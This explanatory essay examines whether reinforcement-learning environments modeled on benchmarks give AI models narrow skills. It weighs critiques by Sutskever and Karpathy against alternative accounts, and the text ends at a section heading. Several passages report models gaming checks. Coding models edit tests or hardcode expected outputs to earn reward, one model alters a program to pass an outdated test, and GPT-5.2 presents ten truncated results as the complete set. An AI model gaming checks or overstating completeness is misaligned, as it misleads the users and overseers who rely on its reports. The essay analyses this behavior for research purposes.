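# Do training environments modeled on benchmarks give AI models narrow, test-shaped skills?

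## Benchmarks, training environments and why they resemble each other

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a constructed setting with tasks, tools and a way of scoring attempts, which developers use to train a model. The two are built in nearly the same way. This matters because companies now train their language models at length in such environments, while much of the public still judges the models by benchmarks, and some critics claim that companies model the environments on the benchmarks. Assessing that claim requires knowing how the training works and what a single test item contains.

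### How a model learns from a score

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) until it predicts well how a text continues. The company Reflection AI, for instance, used 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, to pretrain the model it describes in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining produces a "base model", which has broad information but is not trained for a particular job. Post-training then prepares the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training makes rewarded behavior more likely.

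Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks where a machine can check success, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the environment trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the loop. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, clicking a button or searching documents. It makes an attempt. A verifier, which may be a program, a suite of tests or a second model working from a rubric, gives the attempt a score, and the training software alters the weights so that successful strategies become more likely. (In a test, the usual word for the verifier is "grader".)

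In symbols, let π_θ be the model with weights θ, let τ be the record of one whole attempt, and let R(τ) be its reward, a number from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights that maximize the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ

The simplest method raises the probability of each action in an attempt in proportion to the reward the attempt earned. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, start from this method and then use a refinement, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task, eight in their case. If two of the eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The update pushes the model towards what it did in each success and, more weakly, away from what it did in each failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed,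 the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Developers therefore want tasks that the model they are training sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. Reflection AI gathered several million tasks, kept nearly one million of the hardest and best made, and ran more than 100 million attempts in four weeks.

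Training rewards whatever passes the verifier, even if it isn't what the developers intended. A coding model can earn reward by editing the tests or writing the expected outputs directly into its program, which practitioners call reward hacking. Reflection AI used a second model to inspect the software and terminal solutions that passed their verifiers, and set the correctness score to zero wherever that model found cheating.

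### One coding task, taken apart

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used coding benchmark built from the ordinary records of open-source programming. On the website GitHub, users of a program can file "issues" that report bugs or ask for features. Programmers respond with "pull requests", which propose changes to the code, and careful programmers add tests to show that the changes work. SWE-bench builds each item from the code, the issue and the tests.

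Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the tests for each pull request before and after applying the programmer's fix, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed items whose tests called functions that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess the names. That left 2,294 items, 850 of them from a single project, the web framework Django.

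For each item, the model gets the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the repository, the project's whole body of code, as it stood just before the fix (438,000 lines on average), but not the tests. It returns a patch, or list of edits, and the grader applies it and runs the tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests check that the fault is fixed, and "pass-to-pass" tests check that nothing else has broken. The item counts as solved only if all the tests pass. The model's patch does not have to resemble the human fix, which serves as a reference solution. Claude 2, the best model in the first trials, solved 1.96 percent of the items.

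*SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training coding agents (models that act through tools), defines a coding task as a repository, the commit that specifies which version to use, a problem description and a set of unit tests. The reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise. A task defined this way could be used in either a benchmark or a training run.

Reflection AI's own training tasks support this. Software agents took past changes from code repositories, worked out how to install and run the code from before each change, and wrote a verifier for each task. A task was usable only if its verifier failed before the reference change and passed after it.

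| Part | Item in SWE-bench | Coding task in Beam's training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Repository just before the human fix | Executable snapshot of a repository before the change |
| Instruction | Text of the GitHub issue | Problem statement, rewritten where unclear |
| Scoring | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests from the project | Verifier written by a software agent, with the same two checks |
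| Reference solution | The programmer's patch | A reference implementation |

Other developers do much the same. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model, describes a pipeline that extracts fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests from real pairs of issues and pull requests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

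Researchers began producing training data alongside benchmarks early on. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training examples with SWE-bench, but did not require them to include tests, so the examples were better suited to imitation learning than to reinforcement learning. SWE-Gym, released in 2024, did include tests, and *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) credits it as the first public training environment to combine real repositories, issue descriptions and working tests. A later project, SWE-smith, created around 50,000 tasks from 128 projects by inserting bugs into working code, and SWE-bench's website now directs readers to it if they want to train a model. The subtitle of *SWE-Factory* (2025) advertises a single automated pipeline for producing both training data and evaluation benchmarks.

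The makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, seem not to have planned for its use in training. In *Motivation*, a note on Harbor, the software they built next, they recall their surprise that people were using the benchmark to run RL. Harbor now supports both evaluation and training, and Thinking Machines' *Harbor RL*, a set of instructions for training on tasks in Harbor's format, uses Terminal-Bench 2.0 as its example. Outside programming, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) presents a simulated workplace, designed for evaluation, as an effective place to train. More generally, Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes benchmarks as "almost by construction verifiable environments".

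Training environments can resemble benchmarks without having been copied from them. Two teams that separately set out to turn GitHub's history into machine-checkable tasks would probably arrive at similar ones, because they would be working from the same kind of records and under the same limits on what a machine can check. But a benchmark has to stay fixed so that scores from different months can be compared, while a training pool can change. Reflection AI, for example, kept removing tasks from its pool as its model found ways to cheat on them. Loopholes also do more harm in a training verifier than in a benchmark's grader. The model is checked by the verifier repeatedly and changes in response, so exploiting a loophole that would spoil only a few test results can become a habit.

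### Who builds environments, and what kinds exist

Mathematics and code came first because their answers are the easiest to check. A mathematics problem often needs only the question and its answer. For computer use, builders make imitations of websites and programs. Barber and Denain's examples are a copy of Airbnb where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel where it must build a pivot table. One imitation can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly holds one. Office workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, were a major area of growth when Barber and Denain wrote.

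Scoring gets harder as the work gets less like mathematics. Z.ai's GLM-5 team built an environment for making slides, with a verifier that renders the slides and checks their layout. A layout check can catch text that runs off the page, but it is unlikely to catch a dull argument. Coding has a milder form of this problem. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees observed that many solutions may pass the unit tests, and some are better designed than others.

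Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 young companies that sell environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older suppliers of human-labeled data, such as Surge and Mercor, also sell them, and AI developers build many of their own. Reflection AI used open-source collections, vendors and its own pipelines. Most of the young companies keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. Outsiders can therefore seldom compare a leading company's training tasks with a benchmark, so much of the argument about how similar they are must rest on inference.

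### Held-out tasks and new environments

A high benchmark score means little if the model has trained on the same questions. Developers therefore hold some tasks out of training and use them only for measurement. Jimenez and colleagues took their training examples from 37 repositories, none of which appears in the benchmark. Reflection AI's engineers cut each training sample and each benchmark item into overlapping strings of seven characters, and excluded the sample if at least 80 percent of all the distinct strings in the pair appeared in both.

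This catches copies and near-copies, but the company concedes that it can miss paraphrases and translations. It also isn't meant to catch a different bug in a different repository with the same sort of issue text and tests. A benchmark-modeled environment consists of tasks like that. Their form, tools or scoring resemble the benchmark's, but none is a copy of a benchmark item, so the environment can pass every check for leaked answers.

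So "held out" covers some tasks that are much closer to the training than others. To tell them apart, we can use the distinction that Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw between an environment and a task in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*. They define an environment as the possible states, the available actions and the rules by which actions change the state. A task adds a goal with its reward, a starting point and a stopping point. For example, finding the exit and patrolling the corridors are two tasks that can be set in the same maze.

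Xi and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. An agent trained in WebShop, a simulated online shop, faces a new task when it must buy a different product there. It faces a new environment in ALFWorld, a simulated household, where it needs different background knowledge, receives different kinds of observations and uses different commands. They complain that most published evaluations test agents only in the environment where they trained. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) tests a case in between. It keeps training and test tasks separate and also withholds from training one harness, the software layer that presents tools to the model and relays its actions, while the environments and verifiers stay the same.

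A task is in distribution if it is similar enough to the training tasks that the model needs no new kind of skill. Transfer is improvement on tasks of a kind that the training left out. There is no agreed way to measure similarity, and much of the dispute stems from this. Reflection AI kept every task in its evaluation suite out of the RL data. But the training included a lot of software engineering, so a gain on a held-out software benchmark may well be a gain on in-distribution tasks. The run contained no search or browsing tasks until it was 83 percent complete, so a gain before that point on BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, is much more likely to be transfer.

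Current models are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, describes systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, and it warns that benchmark results often seem to overstate practical usefulness. The question is how much of this unevenness comes from training environments modeled on benchmarks. Practice on test-shaped tasks might give a model skills that work only on tasks close to the test, or skills that carry over to work for which nobody has built an environment.

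## The argument that labs train on tasks shaped like tests

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, set out one version of the critique in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models do so well on hard "evals" (evaluations, mostly benchmarks) while their economic impact lags far behind. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model apologizes again and brings back the first.

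Sutskever had two possible explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded and narrowly focused, so they fail at basic things. The second concerns how developers choose training tasks. They hardly had to choose data for pretraining, because they used everything, but for RL they must decide which of an enormous number of possible environments to build. A researcher who wants the new model to look good at its release may well ask what training would help on a particular test. Sutskever thinks people do "take inspiration from the evals" in this way, and do it inadvertently. Presumably he means that they don't intend to make the model narrow, since the researcher he imagines is deliberately trying to raise a score.

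Better environments might fix the narrowness if the choice of environments causes it, but not if RL itself does. Sutskever also said that the choice of environments explains much of the gap only if models generalize poorly as well. A model that generalized well would get better at other work by practicing test-like tasks, so it would hardly matter what inspired them.

Patel replied that the real reward hackers are the human researchers who focus too much on the evals. The comparison is apt because a company that builds environments around a benchmark may get a model that scores well but lacks the general ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

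### Two students of competitive programming

Patel also asked why a model that becomes superhuman at coding competitions should not become a more tasteful programmer in general. Sutskever answered by comparing two students. One resolves to be the best competitive programmer, practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers gather every competition problem they can find and generate variations to train on as well.

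We expect more of the second student because a high result after little practice is evidence of general talent, whereas the same result after long practice may be due to the practice. This doesn't imply that the 10,000 hours did the first student any harm. The analogy is therefore a reason to discount the scores of heavily trained models, but not to think that training made them worse at anything, so it does little to support the idea that RL makes models single-minded.

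It also leaves the second student's advantage unexplained. When Patel asked what the student had before the 100 hours, Sutskever called it the "it" factor. He did not accept that pretraining supplies the same thing and said he saw no human analogue to pretraining.

### Karpathy and "benchmaxxing"

Andrej Karpathy came to a similar view in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which he posted on X and his blog on December 19, 2025. He wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks that year because any task that can be checked automatically can also be trained on, either with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) or with weaker methods such as training on synthetic examples. He argued that teams at AI labs "inevitably" build environments next to the "little pockets of the embedding space occupied by benchmarks", meaning that the training tasks resemble the benchmark tasks.

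A language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists, so we can picture them as neighbors in an abstract space, where the tasks in any one benchmark fill a small region. According to Karpathy, training on neighboring tasks sharply raises a model's ability in that region, which gives the model a jagged profile of abilities. "Training on the test set" normally means contamination, where a model has been trained on the benchmark's own items. Karpathy calls it "a new art form", presumably because a team can now get much of the benefit without using those items.

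He calls this process "benchmaxxing". *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for any training toward benchmark success that departs from what users care about. Heiner's examples include LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between answers from unnamed models and the trick is to win votes through presentation. A model asked for the time, for instance, replies with bold text, emoji and a bulleted list of options.

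In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) applies the word "benchmaxxing" to published scores for coding agents. Judged by those scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would have ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 in one week of September 2026, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie objects that companies publish such scores with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools behind them. A comparison of these scores can mislead even if no model was trained on test-like tasks, so it isn't evidence for Karpathy's claim.

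Karpathy has since shifted his emphasis. In Sequoia Capital's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), a conversation from April 2026, he said that models' jagged profile depends on both whether a skill is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. He said labs build many environments for code because code is worth a lot of money, and leave out other skills that a machine could check because they are not very useful. Users have to discover which skills the training covered. One of his examples was a model that can restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines but advises a customer who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 meters away.

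Karpathy also recalled that chess ability jumped between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He believes this happened because OpenAI had added a great deal of chess data to pretraining, though many people credited general progress. His account is secondhand, from something he read on the internet, and it concerns pretraining rather than RL. Still, it illustrates how an outsider can mistake a decision about data for a rise in general ability.

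On this later account, labs chase revenue rather than benchmark scores, so models should be strongest at the skills customers want most. If labs were chasing scores, models should instead be strongest wherever there is a prominent benchmark, even for skills that few people would pay for. Programming, where models have improved most conspicuously, has both famous benchmarks and eager customers, so progress there doesn't show which account is right.

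Karpathy thinks the training yields more than test scores. In the same conversation, he described December 2025, the month of his complaint about benchmarks, as a clear turning point in his own programming. He said the code that agents gave him "just came out fine" and that he could not remember when he had last corrected it. Sutskever does not seem to have returned to the subject in public.

### The argument in steps

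Neither of them set the argument out formally, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Public benchmark scores shape a company's reputation, so companies want high scores.
2. Companies cannot train on every possible task, so they must choose their RL environments.
3. They choose largely by how much an environment should raise benchmark scores.
4. What a model learns in an environment stays mostly local, helping on similar tasks and much less on others.
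5. Therefore, benchmark scores rise faster than usefulness in ordinary work.

The conclusion needs premise 4, because if learning spread widely, even training aimed at high scores would improve ordinary work too. Premise 3 is needed to explain why tests in particular overstate the models' abilities. Without it, local learning would still make models uneven, but their strengths might lie in any area where companies happened to build environments.

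Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and the tasks are expensive to buy and to train on. Several people whom Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite Mechanize's estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a company that picks a poor task usually wastes more on computing than it paid for the task.

Heiner offers a plausible mechanism for premise 1. A huge audience needs help choosing a model, but few people can judge a benchmark's methods, so they go by its popularity. Companies certainly put effort into leaderboards. Heiner cites a finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 and did not disclose the tests.

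But scores may matter less than they did. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert says that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal headline scores, and people found the differences by using the models. He concludes that reactions based on benchmarks "barely matter" at the frontier. That may be true for experts choosing between two leading models, but a company whose model scored 20 points lower would probably still have to explain the gap.

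Experiments that train agents in one environment and test them in another can show directly whether learning stays local. An example from ordinary software, in Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse*, illustrates the worry. Luu had an AI agent write a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns, and left it for a month to improve the engine's speed on a fairly comprehensive benchmark suite. Luu told the agent not to overfit but hardly supervised it. On the suite, the new engine became 1.4 times as fast as an established engine that is probably the fastest of its kind. On a second set of tests, which the agent had not worked on, the new engine was 10 times slower, and some cases ran for so long that Luu gave up waiting.

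The engine is a fixed program and cannot apply learning to new problems as a language model can, so its failure is weak evidence about how far RL generalizes. It does show that a large and varied benchmark is not enough to prevent overfitting. Luu then told the agent that the result would be evaluated on hidden tests, and the engine's performance became moderately more general.

### What selection by score does

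Premises 3 and 4 don't have to be true without exception for scores to outrun usefulness. Suppose that a company has a large pool of candidate environments. Training on any of them would bring some gain on benchmarks, B, and some gain in real work, W. Measure both in standard deviations from the average of the pool. Suppose also that the gains are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that W depends on B through a straight line plus random scatter:

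W = ρB + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

Here ρ is the correlation between the two gains, and ε is the scatter, which averages zero and is independent of B.

The company picks the top tenth by benchmark gain, which means every environment with B above 1.28. For a bell curve, the average of the selected part is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share selected:

average B = 0.1755 / 0.10 ≈ 1.75

The scatter averages to zero, so the average W of the chosen environments is about 1.75ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, their advantage in real work is about 0.88 standard deviations, half their advantage on benchmarks, and roughly one in six of them is below the pool's average for real work. With a correlation of 0.2, the advantage is about 0.35 standard deviations, one fifth of that on benchmarks, and more than one in three are below the pool's average.

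In both cases, a company that picks environments by benchmark gain does better at real work than one that picks at random, so the example doesn't support the idea that chasing scores makes models worse. It does imply that anyone who uses the benchmark gain to estimate the gain in real work will overestimate it, by a factor of two in one case and five in the other. Stricter selection widens the gap between the two gains. If the company takes only the top 1% of environments, the average benchmark advantage rises to about 2.67, while at a correlation of 0.2 the advantage in real work rises only to 0.53.

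The correlation between benchmark scores and performance on real work depends on how far learning spreads beyond the training environment and how closely the benchmarks resemble that work. A benchmark that sampled real work faithfully would give a high correlation even if learning didn't spread at all. Critics of benchmarks and critics of RL can therefore agree that there is a gap between benchmark and real-world performance but disagree about its cause.

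Real selection will differ from the example in at least two ways. First, companies can't measure the gain from one environment exactly. Lambert reports that when the developers of the open model Olmo 3 repeated the same tests on the same models, scores on most of the benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points. Noise of that size could easily hide a small true gain, and a company that selects on noisy estimates gets less of both kinds of gain. Second, the straight line may be too optimistic. Heiner argues that optimizing for a benchmark at first improves human ratings, then leaves them flat, and eventually lowers them while the score keeps rising. A straight line with a positive slope excludes that eventual decline.

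### How labs choose their environments

Premise 3 is about what happens inside companies, and the critics' own testimony is weak evidence for it. Sutskever prefaced his account of teams that keep producing new environments with "From what I hear". He had left OpenAI in 2024, and Karpathy says RLVR became a major stage of training in 2025. Job postings at xAI and Anthropic, cited by Barber and Denain, show that such teams exist. Sutskever says he thinks these teams take their ideas from the evals. Karpathy states this as a fact about labs in general but gives no example.

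Lambert has trained models himself, including the open model Tülu 3, and his lecture comes closer to describing practice. According to Lambert, labs "hillclimb" on about 50 prioritized evals, trying changes and keeping those that raise the scores, and then report results on a public subset. In the work he teaches, developers use benchmark scores to choose the training data mix, the training settings and the model version to release. If the leading labs choose environments the same way, premise 3 is close to the truth.

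One can infer only a limited amount from this, because an internal eval may measure something that no public benchmark covers. Lambert says that internal evals are mainly useful for reducing noise when developers compare training runs. Outsiders also can't tell which public benchmarks a lab held out and which it hillclimbed on, because, as Lambert observes, no lab discloses this.

Barber and Denain's 18 interviews suggest that labs have other motives, and nobody they quote says that labs choose environments to raise public scores. The founder of an environment company told them that labs look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected office workflows to grow quickly because they are both. Another founder had seen coding environments move away from SWE-bench-style tasks toward the tools engineers actually work with, such as GitHub, a project tracker and a code editor. A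 third said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and a seller would have little reason to worry about transfer if customers wanted only scores. A researcher stressed the importance of knowing how people really use the tools.

That silence is weak evidence. Barber and Denain asked what environments look like, how labs use them and what makes a good one. Many of their interviewees were sellers, who don't always know what a customer does with an environment after buying it. Some details even suggest the opposite. One interviewee thought the best people for the job are probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used". Prime Intellect, which pays outsiders to build environments, offered bounties for some based on prominent benchmarks.

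The demand for what is "quantifiable" may matter more than any of this. Even a lab that never looked at a leaderboard would prefer tasks that a program can score, so it would select for gains that are easy to measure, much as in the worked example. Training can also shape benchmarks. Lambert argues that popular benchmarks reflect the training practices of their time, and that they followed developers from chat to mathematics and code, and then to agents. For both reasons, a close resemblance between environments and benchmarks doesn't by itself show that anyone was trying to raise benchmark scores.

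Researchers who publish their environments are more open about what they are aiming at, although most of them work on smaller models than the leading labs do. One such target is Terminal-Bench. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) uses version 2.0 as its main benchmark and counts 89 tasks in it, which is far too few to train on. *Endless Terminals* (2026) criticizes earlier projects for training on evaluation benchmarks, which risked overfitting to a narrow range of tasks. It instead uses a program that generates terminal tasks without limit and keeps a task only if a capable model can solve it. The new tasks are more varied, but they have much the same form as the benchmark's.

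*Tmax* (2026) supplies 13,565 generated environments, about 150 times the number of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and opens its conclusion with the best Terminal-Bench result among open models under 10 billion parameters. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), which describes a system for training agents, labels its evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, "in-domain" and treats Terminal-Bench and two web benchmarks as out-of-domain. This frank labeling lets readers see which score followed practice on the same kind of task. Companies that publish a single table of scores seldom make the distinction.

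Training can also resemble a test in the software it runs on. *T1* (2026), on another terminal agent, reports a score of 71 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 43.8 and 49.4 percent for its two starting models. The training used no tasks from the paper's three test suites, but it ran on the same software stack as the evaluation. Lambert sees this arrangement spreading because developers then need to write an environment only once. Since the model was tested on new tasks in familiar software, the score alone can't show how much of the gain would remain in unfamiliar software.

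*Tmax* also contains evidence against the critics. Its training improved results on SWE-bench Verified and on AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't involve a terminal. Environments built with one benchmark in mind can evidently teach skills that help on others, though SWE-bench Verified and AIME are also tests with answers that a machine can check.

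## Three other explanations of uneven performance

Sutskever and Karpathy attribute the gap between scores and usefulness to labs choosing training tasks with tests in mind. Other people agree that models are uneven but explain it differently. Some think that most environments are too crude or too few to teach good working habits. Others think that skills are largely separate, so a model is good at whatever its developer has paid for. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that developers can train a model well only where they can simulate the work accurately. The first group rejects the premise that what a model learns has to stay close to the tasks it trained on. Lee and the second group mostly accept that premise, but doubt that the pursuit of scores determines what models learn.

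### Environments that teach working habits

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments, makes the fullest case that good environments teach a way of working. It trained a model on office tasks that involved no coding, and the model got better at coding too. Surge AI explains this with what it calls the goal loop. An agent defines a goal, takes an action toward it, observes the result, updates its picture of the situation and compares that picture with the goal. Then it stops or acts again.

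Real tasks are hard because they contain repeated subtasks nested inside one another. An agent that must recommend which software contracts to renew has to find the contracts, collect figures on spending and use, make the figures comparable and look into odd cases. A step can succeed while the whole task fails. For example, converting every contract to a monthly cost makes comparison easy, but it can hide that one annual contract renews automatically next week.

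Surge says that training made the model run this loop more reliably and added little new knowledge. In one coding task, the model had to preserve certain line-ending characters. Before training, it kept them until an old test required the opposite, then changed the program to pass the test. After training, it recognized that the test reflected the old behavior and kept the characters. In an office task, the untrained model built a list of 44 books from part of a spreadsheet and declared the list complete. The trained model checked that two views of the workbook contained the same 347 authors before relying on either. Surge compares this to a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and returns a better code reviewer, having learned to trace how a new venue affects the caterer's schedule and to inspect the room before guests arrive.

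A model might learn habits instead of tricks because habits can earn reward on more of its tasks. Surge's tasks covered 27 categories of work. If they were spread evenly, a trick that worked in only one category would earn extra reward on fewer than 4 percent of them, while a habit of checking could earn it on nearly all. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, also from Surge, makes a similar case for realistic environments, arguing that agents trained in simplified settings may learn rules of thumb that work only there. Its simulated computer shop has conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and a search tool that returns at most ten results without indicating when there are more. When asked for all the November orders for a product, GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to November 18, and reported them as the full set.

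*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 tasks in a simulated shop to rank the abilities that ordinary work requires. Tool use is the most basic, followed by planning, adaptability, groundedness (keeping to the facts of the situation) and common-sense reasoning. If this ranking is right, a model could do well on tests of tool use and still fail at ordinary work because it lacks the higher abilities.

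Other advocates put more weight on the number of environments than on their realism. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, which also sells environments, wrote in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that RL at the time produced abilities that deteriorated quickly outside the training contexts. They compared this with language modeling before GPT-3, when developers had to fine-tune a model for each task, and expected training across thousands of varied environments to bring an advance like GPT-3's. They estimate that a lab would need tasks worth roughly 10,000 years of human work to spend as much computing on RL as on pretraining. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each.

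Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a version of this view in a February 2026 interview, Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalized poorly, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, could do tasks it had not been trained for. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei expects generalization from RL to improve in the same way as developers move from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds environments to get generalization and isn't trying to teach the model every possible skill.

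The main problem with this view is that its evidence is mostly benchmark scores, many of them published by companies that sell the remedy. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises "Published gains on public benchmarks" and SWE-bench-compatible coding tasks. The company also writes benchmarks, such as *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests agents on professional work. Its commercial interest doesn't make its account false, but strict graders reward a model for meeting every written requirement and checking its work before it stops, whether the task is a spreadsheet or a program. A gain on unfamiliar coding tests may therefore show that the model has improved at graded tasks in general, and users with vaguer requests might notice much less improvement.

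Surge calls its account a behavioral interpretation, based on aggregate statistics and a manual review of dozens of paired attempts. But all the examples it presents are tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. Tasks that it passed before and failed afterwards might reveal harmful habits. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes a coding model that scored 11 percent higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, but was prone to "overthinking and excessive self-verification". A grader that ignores time would not penalize repeated checks, but a person waiting for the answer would probably object to them. *Corecraft* leaves for future work a comparison with deliberately degraded versions of the same environment, which would isolate the effect of realism.

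Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that better environments probably drove much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements are already part of the trend. The essay is about the speed of progress and doesn't deny that skills transfer. But if environments have been improving for two years and models remain uneven, good environments are either still rare or not enough to fix the unevenness.

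### Skills bought one at a time

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which looks like a sign of general ability. Greg Burnham offers a second explanation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work, which would also make scores rise together.

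The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let e_j be the effort a developer puts into skill j, and let S_j be the model's score on a test of that skill. In the simplest form of each world:

Deep: S_j = f_j(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n)

Contingent: S_j = f_j(e_j)

Here f_j is a function that rises with effort. If a developer increases its effort on every skill from one model to the next, all the scores rise together in both worlds, so Burnham says that benchmark scores look the same in either, to a first approximation. The scores differ when a developer neglects a skill. If e_j is zero, the score on that skill still rises in the deep world because of effort spent on other skills, but it stays the same in the contingent world.

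AI has produced both narrow and general systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized systems on many language tasks. Burnham finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a secondary pattern in the scores. Claude models are unusually good at agentic tasks and less good at advanced mathematics, which roughly matches Anthropic's priorities. He thinks the labs' heavy spending on specialized environments may be stronger evidence, but adds that they might spend the money even if RL generalized very well.

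Patel pressed Amodei on that spending, asking why companies build environments to teach a model Slack if it will soon learn on the job. Amodei replied that breadth of training produces generalization. The purchases alone don't show whether he is right, because they are also consistent with the contingent view, on which the model learns Slack because somebody paid for Slack training.

On the contingent view, the remedy for uneven performance is to widen the suite of training environments, which doesn't require any advance in generalization. Patel raised this option with Sutskever, suggesting that a lab could add environments until they covered good judgment in building applications as well as coding competitions. The other option he described was to find a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve elsewhere. Burnham quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asked how far one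 can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution" and called it one of the trillion-dollar questions. Burnham doubts that there is a limit in principle, but if the contingent view is right, every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for", and broad progress lasts only as long as the investment does.

Microsoft recommends nearly this procedure to businesses. A team defines good work in its field, turns the definition into an evaluation set, trains the model until it reliably passes, then repeats the process with a harder set. The team is openly training toward a test, and the value of doing so depends on how well the evaluation set represents the team's work.

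Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) similarly says that Mechanize has an engineer spend about a week on each environment, patching one observed failure in a leading model. Reed quotes Zhengdong Wang's remark that each increase in scale used to bring bundles of abilities, but "now we put in the work to unlock each one". Mechanize's founders hope that enough of these patches will eventually add up to general ability. Reed sees no compelling evidence of this so far and complains that Amodei, when challenged, always falls back on the analogy with GPT-2.

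As a rough calculation, suppose one skill takes 1,000 tasks, the size of *Corecraft*'s training set, and each task costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 in computing, the estimate Barber and Denain cite. One skill then costs $3.4 million. Redwood Research considered $1 billion a plausible sum for a leading company to spend on environments in 2025. A lab could buy about 300 skills with that. That is a lot, but a single profession may involve dozens, and a lab will need new tasks once the old ones become too easy for its models.

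The view is hard to test from outside the labs. If a model succeeds at something unexpected, a defender can say that the lab must have trained it on something similar, and if it fails, that nobody paid to train the skill. Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether scores on it follow the general trend. But he concedes that outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. The strict form of the view also conflicts with evidence already mentioned, such as *Tmax*'s gains in mathematics after training in a terminal. A milder form, in which skills overlap but training helps less as tasks become less similar, is consistent with those gains, but it is close to the critics' own premise that learning stays mostly local.

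### What developers can simulate

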